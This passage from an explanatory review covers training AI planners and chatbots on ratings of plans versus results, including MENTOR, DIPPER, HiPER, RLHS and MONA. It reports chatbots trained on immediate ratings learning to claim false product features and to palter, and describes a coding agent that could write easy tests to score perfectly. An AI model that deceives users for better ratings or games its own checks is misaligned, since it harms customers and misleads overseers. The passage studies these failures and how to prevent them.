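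Only the last row of the table involves luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good choice when the van is far from the destination and a bad choice when it is close, wherever the van comes out. The question about decision-making again made no significant difference, and the share of choices that matched regret was slightly lower than in the control group. This agrees with Baron and Hershey, whose participants showed outcome bias despite instructions to judge the thinking behind a decision.

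A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did have some effect. It was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but by one statistical measure it instead brought their choices significantly closer to what regret would predict. One guess is that it led people to picture themselves before the tunnel's result was known. The result needs repeating because each group had only ten people and the tests treated every choice as separate evidence. In the first rewording experiment, the researchers also discarded data from 33 of 60 people, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, so ordinary raters might be harder to steer than the participants who remained.

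### Regret assumes an ideal executor

Even a rater who followed the regret model perfectly could misjudge a planner. Q\* is the average result when every later decision is the best possible, but the executor makes the decisions that follow the plan and may not make the best ones.

Plans A and B from the start of this reference succeed 90 and 70 percent of the time with the executor that raters imagine, but 40 and 65 percent with the real one. If the imagined executor is the best possible one and there are no other plans, V\* is 0.90, so plan A has a regret of 0 and plan B a regret of 0.20. The rater therefore chooses plan A, as the plan raters did. Rating by regret removes the effect of luck in the run, but it brings back the plan raters' mistake about the executor.

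Counting regret from the executor's steps as well would correct the ranking. Each clumsy reach or dropped object adds regret, and over many runs the total averages V\* minus the real success rate. This average is 0.50 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B. But raters would have to judge every movement of a robot arm, and the total would still vary between runs because of the executor's random slips.

Another option is to measure the plan's regret against the real executor, using plan value in place of Q\*. The best available value is then plan B's 0.65, so plan B has a regret of 0 and plan A a regret of 0.25. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho et al., 2025) makes a similar change for agents in general, measuring regret using the policy that produced the recorded behavior. In one of its examples, treating the behavior as if it came from the best possible policy reverses a preference.

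Raters face the same difficulty when they judge an unfinished run. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model a rater's choice between unfinished runs as depending on the reward so far plus whatever the rater expects to follow. They show that an agent can infer the rater's goals even if those expectations are wrong. But a planner also has to learn which plans its executor can carry out. If raters expect a more capable executor than the real one, their ratings of unfinished runs will favor plans that start well and then fail.

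## Rating subgoals while the executor is still learning

In most of the experiments so far, the executor stayed the same while people rated its plans or results. But developers who build an agent from scratch often train the planner and executor together. As the executor improves, a rating of what it achieved goes out of date, while an initially wrong rating of the plan may become accurate.

Most research on this problem uses simulated robots. The planner sets a subgoal, such as a position for the robot to reach, and the executor has a limited number of movements to get there. The same subgoal leads to different results at different points in training, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) compares the planner and executor to a manager and a worker whose shared vocabulary keeps changing its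 meaning.

### One subgoal over four weeks

Suppose a robot in a maze can head for a far doorway or a near one. Its executor reaches the far doorway 20 percent of the time in the first week of training, 40 percent in the second, 60 percent in the third and 80 percent in the fourth. It reaches the near doorway 60 percent of the time throughout. If the robot tries each doorway 100 times a week, its success rate over the four weeks is 50 percent for the far doorway and 60 percent for the near one. A planner that learns from all the records will choose the near doorway, although the executor now reaches the far one more often.

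Chance accounts for only about 2 percentage points of error in 400 attempts, but the estimate for the far doorway is 30 points too low. Raising the average to 60 percent would take another 200 attempts at the new success rate, and a planner that usually chooses the near doorway won't make many of them. Worse, the planner might have stopped choosing the far doorway in the first week, and then the executor would never have had the practice it needed to improve.

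Human comparisons of results have the same problem. Suppose raters watch one attempt at each doorway and prefer whichever succeeded. Out of 100 pairs in the first week, they would prefer the near doorway in 48 and the far one in 8. In the fourth week, they would prefer the far doorway in 32 and the near one in 12. Over all four weeks, they would still prefer the near doorway by three to two, and a reward model trained on every pair would score it higher.

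A plan rater who looks at a map and prefers the far doorway because it is closer to the exit will give the same answer every week while the executor learns. Judged only by success rates, that answer is wrong for the first two weeks and right in the fourth.

Freezing the executor avoids the problem, and so does training the planner and executor in turns. *HiMAC* (2026), which trains language agents, updates the planner while the executor stays fixed, then updates the executor on the best plan found. While a plan is being scored, the executor always takes its most likely action, so randomness in its choices doesn't affect the score. *rSIM* (2025) trains both at once but lowers the weight on the planner's training from 0.7 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

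### Recording a miss as a success

Hindsight relabeling deals with old results by changing the record of what the planner asked for. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot trying to reach a yellow flag. The planner names a point on the way, and the executor makes five movements but ends up somewhere else. In the training record, the method replaces the point the planner named with the point the robot reached. The planner also gets a reward of −1 for each subgoal that doesn't bring the robot to the flag, so it learns to get there in as few subgoals as possible.

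In the maze, relabeling would record every failed attempt at the far doorway as an attempt to reach the place where the robot stopped. The records for the far doorway would then contain only successes, in the first week as well as the fourth. They would never go out of date, but they would no longer show how often the executor succeeds. Levy and colleagues do this on purpose, to train the planner as though the executor were already as good as it could be, much like the executor that plan raters imagine.

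A planner trained only on such records may choose a route that the executor can't manage yet. It also learns nothing about points more than five movements away, and may overrate them. Levy and colleagues address this by testing some of the subgoals. In a test, the executor acts without the random variation it normally uses to explore, and the planner gets a penalty of −5 if the robot misses the subgoal. If one attempt in ten were a test, the records for the far doorway would show 71 percent success in the first week and 98 percent in the fourth. The planner would learn something about the executor's ability from these records, but far less than from the true figures of 20 and 80 percent. Gürtler and colleagues point out that the tests also bring back some non-stationarity.

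In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) instead relabel old records to suit the current executor. For each record, they compare ten possible subgoals and keep the one most likely to make the current executor repeat the recorded movements. Levy and colleagues' method, which assumes a perfect executor, clearly beat this one on three simulated tasks. Levy and colleagues suggest that a planner trained Nachum and colleagues' way may not learn much until the executor stops changing. Assuming a perfect executor can therefore work well if the real one keeps improving, but the assumption stays wrong if the executor never succeeds more than 40 percent of the time.

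Relabeling also assumes that the subgoal describes everything that matters about the result. Gürtler and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to get onto a moving platform. A slow executor and a fast one may reach the same spot, but the platform will be in a different place when each arrives. The researchers therefore have the planner also choose when the executor should arrive. With written plans, someone would also have to describe in words what the executor did instead.

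### MENTOR: preferences within the executor's reach

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a planner on human preferences between subgoals while its executor is still learning. Raters see two cases, each showing the agent's position, the planner's subgoal and the final goal. They choose the better case or call it a tie. A reward model trained on these choices supplies the planner's reward. The executor gets a separate reward for reaching the subgoal.

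Zhou and colleagues expected people to prefer subgoals close to the final goal. A planner trained on such preferences would soon ask for the final goal itself, which is no help to an executor that can't get there yet. They therefore subtract a penalty for subgoals that are too far away:

planner's reward = r(s, g) − α × max(d(s, g) − k, 0)

Here r is the reward model's score for subgoal g in situation s, d is the distance to the subgoal, k is the current limit and α sets the size of the penalty. Another model uses the number of steps the executor took between positions in recent runs to estimate distance, because a point just behind a wall is close in a straight line but can be hard to reach. This model also learns to assign a distance close to 1, the maximum, to subgoals that the executor missed.

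Suppose, for illustration, that the far doorway has a score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6, and the near one has a score of 0.5 and a distance of 0.25. With α at 2 and a limit of 0.3, the far doorway gets 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 and the near one keeps its 0.5, so the planner chooses the near one. Once the limit reaches 0.6, the far doorway gets the full 0.9, so the planner chooses the far doorway, which the raters preferred all along.

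Training repeats these steps:

1. The planner picks subgoals and the executor tries to reach them until the episode ends.
2. The planner and the executor learn from their stored runs.
3. Raters compare pairs from the last few episodes. The reward model learns from the new choices and rescores the planner's old records.
4. The distance model learns from recent runs.
5. The executor attempts a set of test subgoals. If it succeeds often enough, k goes up, and if it fails too often, k goes down.

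The penalty weight α also adjusts itself, growing when the planner exceeds the limit and shrinking when it doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on six simulated tasks. In five, a robot arm moves an object, for example by pushing a block past an obstacle or sliding a drawer, and in the sixth, an agent finds its way through four rooms. MENTOR learned faster than the alternatives, which included an earlier method that also trained a planner on human preferences. On block pushing, it learned more than three times as fast as a standard method based on hindsight relabeling, though 1,000 episodes took 73 percent longer to compute.

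In the four-room task, the agent starts at the bottom right and has to go through both rooms on the left to reach the top right. With the distance limit, the planner's subgoals followed this route from room to room as training went on. Without it, they soon gathered in the last room, before the executor could get there.

But this result is weak evidence about human raters, because a script supplied the preferences in most of the experiments, including this one. In the five robot-arm tasks, the script favored the subgoal with the shorter straight-line distance to the final goal. In the four-room task, it scored subgoals by how far along the route they were. Neither rule accounted for whether the executor could reach the subgoal. The experiment shows that a planner needs a distance limit if its ratings ignore the executor's ability, but people might have taken that ability into account.

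Zhou and colleagues collected human preferences for two tasks, block pushing and the four rooms. People disagreed with the script on 10 to 20 percent of pairs, and the planner learned about as fast from their choices as from the script's. They did only one training run per task with human preferences, compared with five for the script.

A small number of comparisons produced most of the speedup. Without any, the agent needed an average of 3,522 episodes to reach a 100 percent success rate. Ten comparisons every 100 episodes, about 180 in total, cut this to 1,820. Fifty comparisons every 25 episodes cut it to 1,406 but took about 2,800 comparisons in total, roughly 15 times as many.

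### DIPPER: learning directly from preferences

*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents DIPPER, a method that uses no reward model. DIPPER adjusts the planner directly to make it more likely to choose the subgoals in preferred runs and less likely to choose those in the other runs.

They describe the joint training as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization problem inside another. The planner looks for the best subgoals, on the condition that the executor is as good as it can be at reaching them. An executor that is still learning doesn't meet this condition, so DIPPER turns it into a penalty. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, the planner tries to maximize the sum over its subgoals of

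r(s, g) − λ × (V\*(s, g) − V(s, g))

V is the executor's value function, similar to SayCan's. V\* is the value function of the best possible executor, and λ sets the weight of the shortfall between them. The reward r is whatever would explain the preferences, and DIPPER never computes it. Instead, training fits the planner to the preferences through

P(run 1 is preferred to run 2) = σ(S₁ − S₂)

where S is the sum over a run's subgoals of β log π(g | s) + λ(V\* − V). Here π(g | s) is the probability that the planner chooses subgoal g, and β is a constant. Because the shortfall adds to S, a subgoal with a large shortfall needs less probability to explain the same preference, and the planner ends up choosing it less often.

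If V is a success rate and 80 percent is the best any executor can do, the far doorway has a shortfall of 0.6 in the first week and 0 in the fourth. The penalty disappears as the executor learns, as it should. But if no executor could reach some other subgoal more than 20 percent of the time, V and V\* would both be 0.2 and there would be no penalty. The formula as written penalizes what the executor has yet to learn rather than what is unlikely to work. In practice V\* is unknown, and Singh and colleagues approximate it by giving the value function extra training.

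A script, rather than people, supplied the preferences for DIPPER. It compared about 10,000 pairs of runs per task and preferred the run in which the robot was more often at the final goal when its time for a subgoal ran out. These are in effect outcome ratings. Singh and colleagues call the preferences stationary on the grounds that they don't depend on the executor's behavior. But the executor's ability helped determine where the robot ended up, even though a recorded run always gets the same count. The comparisons of the two doorways were just as fixed, and by the fourth week most of them favored the wrong doorway. How far DIPPER avoids this problem probably depends on how quickly new runs outnumber old ones.

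Singh and colleagues tested DIPPER on a maze, two tasks with blocks, and a kitchen task in which a robot arm opens a microwave and turns a gas knob. They compared it with nine alternatives over five training runs each. Levy and colleagues' method and two others did better than DIPPER in the maze. DIPPER did best on the other three tasks, where every method's executor could also learn from one human demonstration. It also beat an earlier method that trains a reward model on such preferences. The researchers removed that method's hindsight relabeling to make the comparison fair.

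Without the shortfall penalty, DIPPER succeeded less often, and its executor ended up farther from the subgoals it was given. Distance from the subgoal is a weak measure by itself, because a planner can get a perfect score by setting the robot's current position as the subgoal. Singh and colleagues found that if λ is too large, the planner keeps choosing trivial subgoals and the robot never reaches the final goal.

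### Checking the subgoal first

An expert who watches a failed run can often tell whether the planner or the executor was at fault. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses this judgment to save expert time.

The expert first checks whether the run succeeded and, if it did, moves on to the next run. If it failed, the expert writes down the correct subgoal for each point where the planner chose one, then goes through the run in order. Where the planner's subgoal was right, the expert checks whether the executor reached it, and corrects the individual movements only if it didn't. The review ends at the first mistake by the planner or the executor, because a good agent would not have been in the situations that followed.

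Suppose a failed run has 100 movements, divided into ten subgoals of ten movements each. Correcting every movement takes 100 labels. With Le and colleagues' method, the expert writes ten subgoals, makes at most ten quick checks and corrects at most ten movements, for a total of at most 30 labels. For a run of 10,000 movements divided into 100 equal subgoals, the maximum is 300 labels instead of 10,000. When the number of subgoals equals the number of movements in each, the ratio between the two totals grows with the square root of the run's length.

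Le and colleagues tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms with pools of lava, using a new layout each time. The agent's success rate approached 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and the method needed a fraction of the movement labels required for correcting whole runs. The expert gave most of these labels early in training, and mainly corrected subgoals once the executor could move reliably between rooms.

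In another version, the expert corrects only subgoals and the executor learns by trial and error. Le and colleagues tried this on the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs more than 200 moves to fetch a key and open a door. The executor practiced only subgoals that the expert agreed with. A comparison method without an expert spent much of its practice on bad subgoals and mostly failed to learn even the second of the four steps. The expert's role took little work, because a person had to list the four subgoals only once.

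The expert's subgoals are still judgments about plans, and they suit an executor that can learn to carry them out. Le and colleagues assume that it can when they calculate the saving. If the executor never learned to reach the far doorway, the expert would keep approving that subgoal and correcting the movements, even though a nearer doorway might have been a better choice.

### HiPER: separate signals without raters

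*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs no expert to separate the credit for planning from the credit for acting. A single language model both plans and acts. At each turn it decides whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if necessary and then chooses an action. HiPER learns two estimates of future reward, one for when the model is about to choose a subgoal and one for when it is already pursuing one.

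Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, with a reward of 1 for success at the end. Again with made-up numbers, the estimated chance of success is 0.50 before the model chooses a subgoal and 0.55 once it has chosen "find a cup." It looks in an empty drawer, and the estimate falls to 0.45. It then picks up a cup from the counter and is ready for a new subgoal, and the estimate rises to 0.70. The planning signal for "find a cup" is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, and the two actions get −0.10 and +0.25. Training therefore reinforces the subgoal but discourages looking in the drawer. The full method also gives each choice some credit for later changes in the estimate. A third signal, for switching subgoals, compares the estimates for the new and old subgoals at the same moment. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, training makes switching more likely.

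HiPER computes these signals from new runs for each update, so results from older versions of the model don't accumulate. This takes many runs, but they are easy to produce in the simulated households and online shop that Peng and colleagues used. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 percent of household tasks and 83.3 percent of shopping tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 percent for the best earlier method.

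With a smaller model, PPO, a standard training method that uses a single signal, succeeded on 68.2 percent of household tasks. It reached 81.3 percent when the model also wrote subgoals, and HiPER reached 95.3 percent. About half of the gain over PPO therefore came from writing subgoals and half from how HiPER assigns credit. Training one model in both roles doesn't always work this well. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026), that approach averaged 41 percent success across four sets of tasks, compared with 48 percent for training only the planner.

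Nobody rated HiPER's subgoals or its results, because the simulators could check whether the model had completed the task. Where no automatic check exists, a person could rate the finished run, and HiPER could divide that rating between planning and acting. But the rating would not show whether a subgoal makes sense to a reader or describes what the model is doing. If the model writes a misleading subgoal and completes the task anyway, training can reward the subgoal too.

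## Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

When someone asks a chatbot what to buy, the chatbot is the planner and the shopper is the executor, and often the rater too. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation with false claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on such ratings and found that satisfaction rose while the purchases got worse. Training on ratings given after a simulated result improved both satisfaction and the purchases.

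### A shop with hidden features

In one scenario, three televisions cost $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, and the customer can see only the prices. The customer insists on 8K resolution. The chatbot has a feature list showing that all three are 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings replied that the first and third had 8K, and the customer bought the first. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the result replied that none of them had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

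Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its true utility:

| Customer's decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys an item without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an item with the feature, with no concern about price | 1 |
| Buys an item with the feature, but wants the lowest price | Cheapest suitable price ÷ price paid |

For example, a customer who wants the lowest price but pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

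A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers in training. It consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and then chose the store with the more satisfying service. This produced 11,000 comparisons for each of two chatbots, built on the old, small models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

They also built settings in which the chatbot recommends restaurants or online courses. As in the shop, each option has eight features, and the chatbot's information lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight improved the advice across the three settings. Their most detailed results are for the shop.

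### Foresight value and hindsight value

The hindsight value of a conversation is the total reward the user collects afterward:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A rater who has not seen the result can only estimate this total. The foresight value is the user's own estimate, and the expected hindsight value is the estimate of a world model, a model that predicts what will happen:

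foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

expected hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible facts s, such as whether the television has 8K. The user's state of mind after the conversation is z, and EU(s, z) is the average total reward if the facts are s and the user acts on z. The formulas differ only in whether they weight the facts by the user's probabilities, b(s | z), which depend on what the chatbot said, or by the world model's probabilities, P(s), which do not.

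Suppose the chatbot has no information on a television's resolution, and 10 percent of such televisions are 8K. If the chatbot gives the customer those odds, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the television is 8K and the customer becomes 90 percent sure, the customer buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the expected hindsight value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Compared with giving the odds, claiming 8K therefore raises the immediate rating but lowers the expected hindsight rating.

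Plan raters who overestimate a robot's grip make a similar mistake, but theirs comes mostly from beliefs they already held. Shoppers base their forecasts largely on what the chatbot tells them, so training the chatbot on those forecasts can make later forecasts steadily less accurate.

### Satisfaction rises and utility falls

Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). After the customer decides, a world model simulates the result, and the customer then rates the service knowing both the conversation and how the purchase turned out. This makes the method a hybrid of rating plans and rating executed outcomes. Raters don't have to wait for a delivery or live with a bad purchase. In the main version, called partial hindsight, customers learn only about the item they bought.

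These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1 like utility:

| Training method | Immediate ratings: satisfaction | Immediate ratings: utility | Partial hindsight: satisfaction | Partial hindsight: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. With PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new replies during training and a reward model scores them, so the chatbot may have more chances to find replies that please customers without helping them.

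With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose toward the maximum during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they needed, since no other decision scores below 0, and would have done better to leave the store. With hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, although satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate ratings. Some of that difference is probably because a truthful chatbot sometimes has to disappoint the customer. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern.

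Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at how immediate ratings had changed the chatbots' claims. They took the cheapest item in each scenario and varied only what the chatbot's information said about the feature the customer wanted. This is how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature:

| Chatbot's information about the feature | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
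|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. The information supported 73 percent of the chatbot's positive claims before training and only 39 percent afterward. The researchers also asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probabilities of its answers as a measure of belief. After training, its claims followed those probabilities much less closely, although it could apparently still tell what its information implied.

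Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of utility before training and 0.89 afterward. A rater who checks each sentence for accuracy could approve such advice, but the outcome of the purchase can still reveal that it was misleading. *Machine Bullshit* shares some authors with the original study and uses the same trained chatbots, so it helps explain the original finding but doesn't independently replicate it.

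### Two hundred people and ten purchases

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one on partial hindsight, with 200 people recruited online. Each person faced one of ten purchases and dealt with one chatbot, so each chatbot had 100 customers. They could ask about the feature or the price and got a reply that the chatbot had generated beforehand. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the regret rate measures how often they did. (This is unrelated to regret in reinforcement learning.)

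| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the result, people rated the two chatbots about equally, even though the first made false claims in 80 percent of the scenarios and the second made none. These immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the second chatbot but not for the first.

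The reported p-values for satisfaction after the result, utility and regret are all below 0.0001. They were calculated as if each person were an independent observation, although people who faced the same purchase and asked the same chatbot the same question read the same reply. Counting scenarios instead of people reduces the sample from 200 to ten. Even so, if the first chatbot made false claims in eight scenarios and the second in none, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

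Real people gave lower ratings than the simulated customers. Llama-2-7B, trained with DPO on immediate ratings, reached an average satisfaction of 0.95 with simulated customers, which corresponds to 4.9 on the 1-to-5 scale. People gave a similarly trained chatbot 3.74. Training on real people's immediate ratings might therefore encourage false claims less strongly. The comparison is rough because the chatbots used different base models.

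Another check supports the simulation. In ten scenarios from the training set, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer always preferred the same store as most of the people, and its purchases matched theirs 95 percent of the time. But ten matches out of ten would occur about one time in 18 even if the simulated customer disagreed with the majority in a quarter of all scenarios.

### Effects outside the shop

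Training on shopping also changed how the chatbots performed on unrelated tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, hindsight training raised accuracy above the original model's and immediate ratings lowered it. On HaluEval, a model has to decide whether a text contains made-up information. These are Llama-3-8B's accuracies:

| | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
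|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| After immediate ratings | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| After hindsight ratings | 58% | 62% | 60% |

The original model was not good at this, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. Immediate ratings removed most of its ability on two of the three tasks, while hindsight ratings slightly improved it. On a test of judgments about acceptable uses of private information, the correlation with the reference answers was 0.615 for the original model, 0.603 after immediate ratings and 0.664 after hindsight ratings. The gains from hindsight ratings are modest, but the results show that immediate ratings also did damage outside shopping.

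### Can errors in the simulation distort the advice?

Simulated results can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much for honesty. The errors don't depend on the chatbot's output, they write, so "the AI agent has no incentive to manipulate them".

The argument holds only if the world model is independent of the conversation, for example because developers leave the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, a world model that reads the false claim that a television has 8K may simulate a customer enjoying an 8K picture. If the model became as confident as the customer in the earlier example, the false claim would again score 0.8 instead of −0.8.

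Independence stops the chatbot from changing the simulation, but training can still reward it for exploiting errors already there. Suppose the world model puts the chance of 8K at 70 percent when it is really 10 percent. A false claim that leads to a purchase gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while giving the true odds gets 0 because the customer leaves, so training would favor the false claim.

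How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the world model overrates some televisions and underrates others at random, no general habit of making false claims is rewarded. But if it consistently overrates televisions with an unspecified resolution, a habit of claiming that they have 8K is rewarded.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulation by replacing Llama-3.1-70B as the world model with Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own base model. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. The weaker model's inaccuracy was therefore much less harmful than asking customers to forecast. But the test didn't vary whether the errors were random or consistent, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to a world model that consistently overrates certain products.

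Human feedback on the world model itself can produce consistent errors. Developers may ask people which of two simulated outcomes looks more realistic, but the answer doesn't show how often either one happens. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that training accurate world models on such comparisons with the usual logistic formula moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes outside the reference set. When the models learned from outcomes instead, the shift was at most 1.4 points.

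The information a customer gets after a purchase can be accurate but incomplete. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no apparent reason to complain, although the true utility was only 0.81. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. Under oracle hindsight, customers get the full information afterward, so this customer could have seen that they had overpaid.

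### From a purchase to a longer plan

Shopping is easy to simulate because the customer chooses one of three products or none, and carrying out the choice takes no skill. The result depends only on whether the product has the feature. For SayCan's drawer requests, the world model would have to predict whether the robot could complete every grasp. If it overestimated the robot's ability, its simulated results would repeat the plan raters' mistake.

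Keeping the planner's words out of the simulation is also harder, because an executor has to read the plan. Developers could separate the two steps, as RLHS does with its customers, by having one model read the plan and choose the actions, and showing a world model only those actions. The planner could then no longer improve the simulated result just by predicting success. The model standing in for the executor would still need to fail about as often as the real one, and in the same places.

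A longer plan also raises the question of how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and monthly rewards run from 0 to 1, the most a user can collect is 10. The error could be as large as 2.5 after 12 months, but is at most 0.06 after 48. These limits assume that the simulation is accurate, and the fourth year is harder to simulate accurately than the first day. A customer can see a new television's resolution as soon as they switch it on, but the effect of an online course on someone's career may take years to appear.

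Luck also affects hindsight ratings. If a chatbot truthfully says that a product has a 70 percent chance of having the feature, three in ten buyers will still be disappointed, and outcome bias may lead them to blame the advice. Simulation makes this easier to correct because a developer can generate twenty results for the same conversation and average the ratings. Averaging removes most of the luck but doesn't correct the world model's consistent errors.

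### Real purchases and longer horizons

Online stores can learn from real outcomes, but they often record them too early. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, describe purchases as reliable evidence that a recommendation succeeded. They trained a shopping agent on logs of conversations that ended in a purchase. The agent ranks products and earns more reward the higher it places the one the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

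By that measure, the customer who bought a 4K television believing it was 8K was a success. The agent can't earn extra reward by persuading new customers, because the purchases in the logs have already happened. But if an earlier chatbot's false claims led to some of those purchases, the new agent will learn to recommend the same products. Liang and colleagues recorded in their human study whether the customer kept or returned the item, which would be closer to hindsight value.

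Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent on what customers wrote next, such as a complaint that a recommendation ignored their budget. This feedback arrives sooner and explains what went wrong, but it also comes before the customer has used the product.

Another option is to ask raters about the longer term. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people compared advice from several models, including one trained to be less quick to validate users' feelings. That model had a 49.5 percent chance of ranking above a standard model on immediate preference, and a 56.3 percent chance when raters judged which advice would help more in the longer term. Raters also thought its advice was somewhat more harmful. The study did not track what happened to anyone afterward. Changing the question changes the forecast, but the forecast is still a foresight value, which a chatbot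 could learn to inflate. Some developers accept that risk to avoid others. MONA, for example, is designed to use an overseer's forecast instead of the final result.

Real long-term results are hard to measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies following users over time are difficult to scale, and that researchers can rarely trace a change in someone's life to a particular behavior of the model because so much else affects it. Such evidence also tends to arrive after developers have trained the model. Simulation avoids this wait. *Beyond Reactive Safety*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, extends simulation from a single user to society, projecting how a model's advice on subjects such as public policy might spread over time. But the further a simulation extends beyond a single purchase, the fewer real outcomes there are to check it against.

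## Approving a first step without rewarding the final result

Ratings given after a purchase exposed the shopping chatbots' false claims. Results are a poorer check when the planner can influence the measurement. A coding agent that writes its own tests, for example, can get a perfect score by writing easy ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method that rewards a plan only for how useful it looks in advance. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because a step earns no reward from later steps. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer judges how much each step will help with the rest of the task.

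### Two update rules

When an agent chooses its first action, the two methods train it to maximize different quantities:

| Method | What the first action should maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r₁ + the average of (γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) |
| MONA | r₁ + A₁ |

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Either method can produce an agent that prepares for later steps. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning finds out by trial and error which preparations increase later rewards, while one trained with MONA learns the preparations that the overseer expects to help.

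If the first step is a plan and the second is its execution, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the plan with the execution's reward, while MONA credits it only with the plan's own rating. Under MONA, the reward for the result still trains the executor but not the planner.

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, says that developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies are already doing something close to it. For a longer task, they might let an agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result.

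### Tests in place of a plan

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. The tests served as the plan because they defined what the code had to do. The same model was both planner and executor, and it learned both jobs during training.

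A frozen copy of the same model graded the tests before any code ran. This grade is a plan rating, although no human gave it. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The model wasn't instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was then the fraction of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character.

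Farquhar and colleagues used the same grades and the same code rewards for both training methods. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the code's reward toward the tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For one problem, the agents had to write code to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and a text made of spaces.

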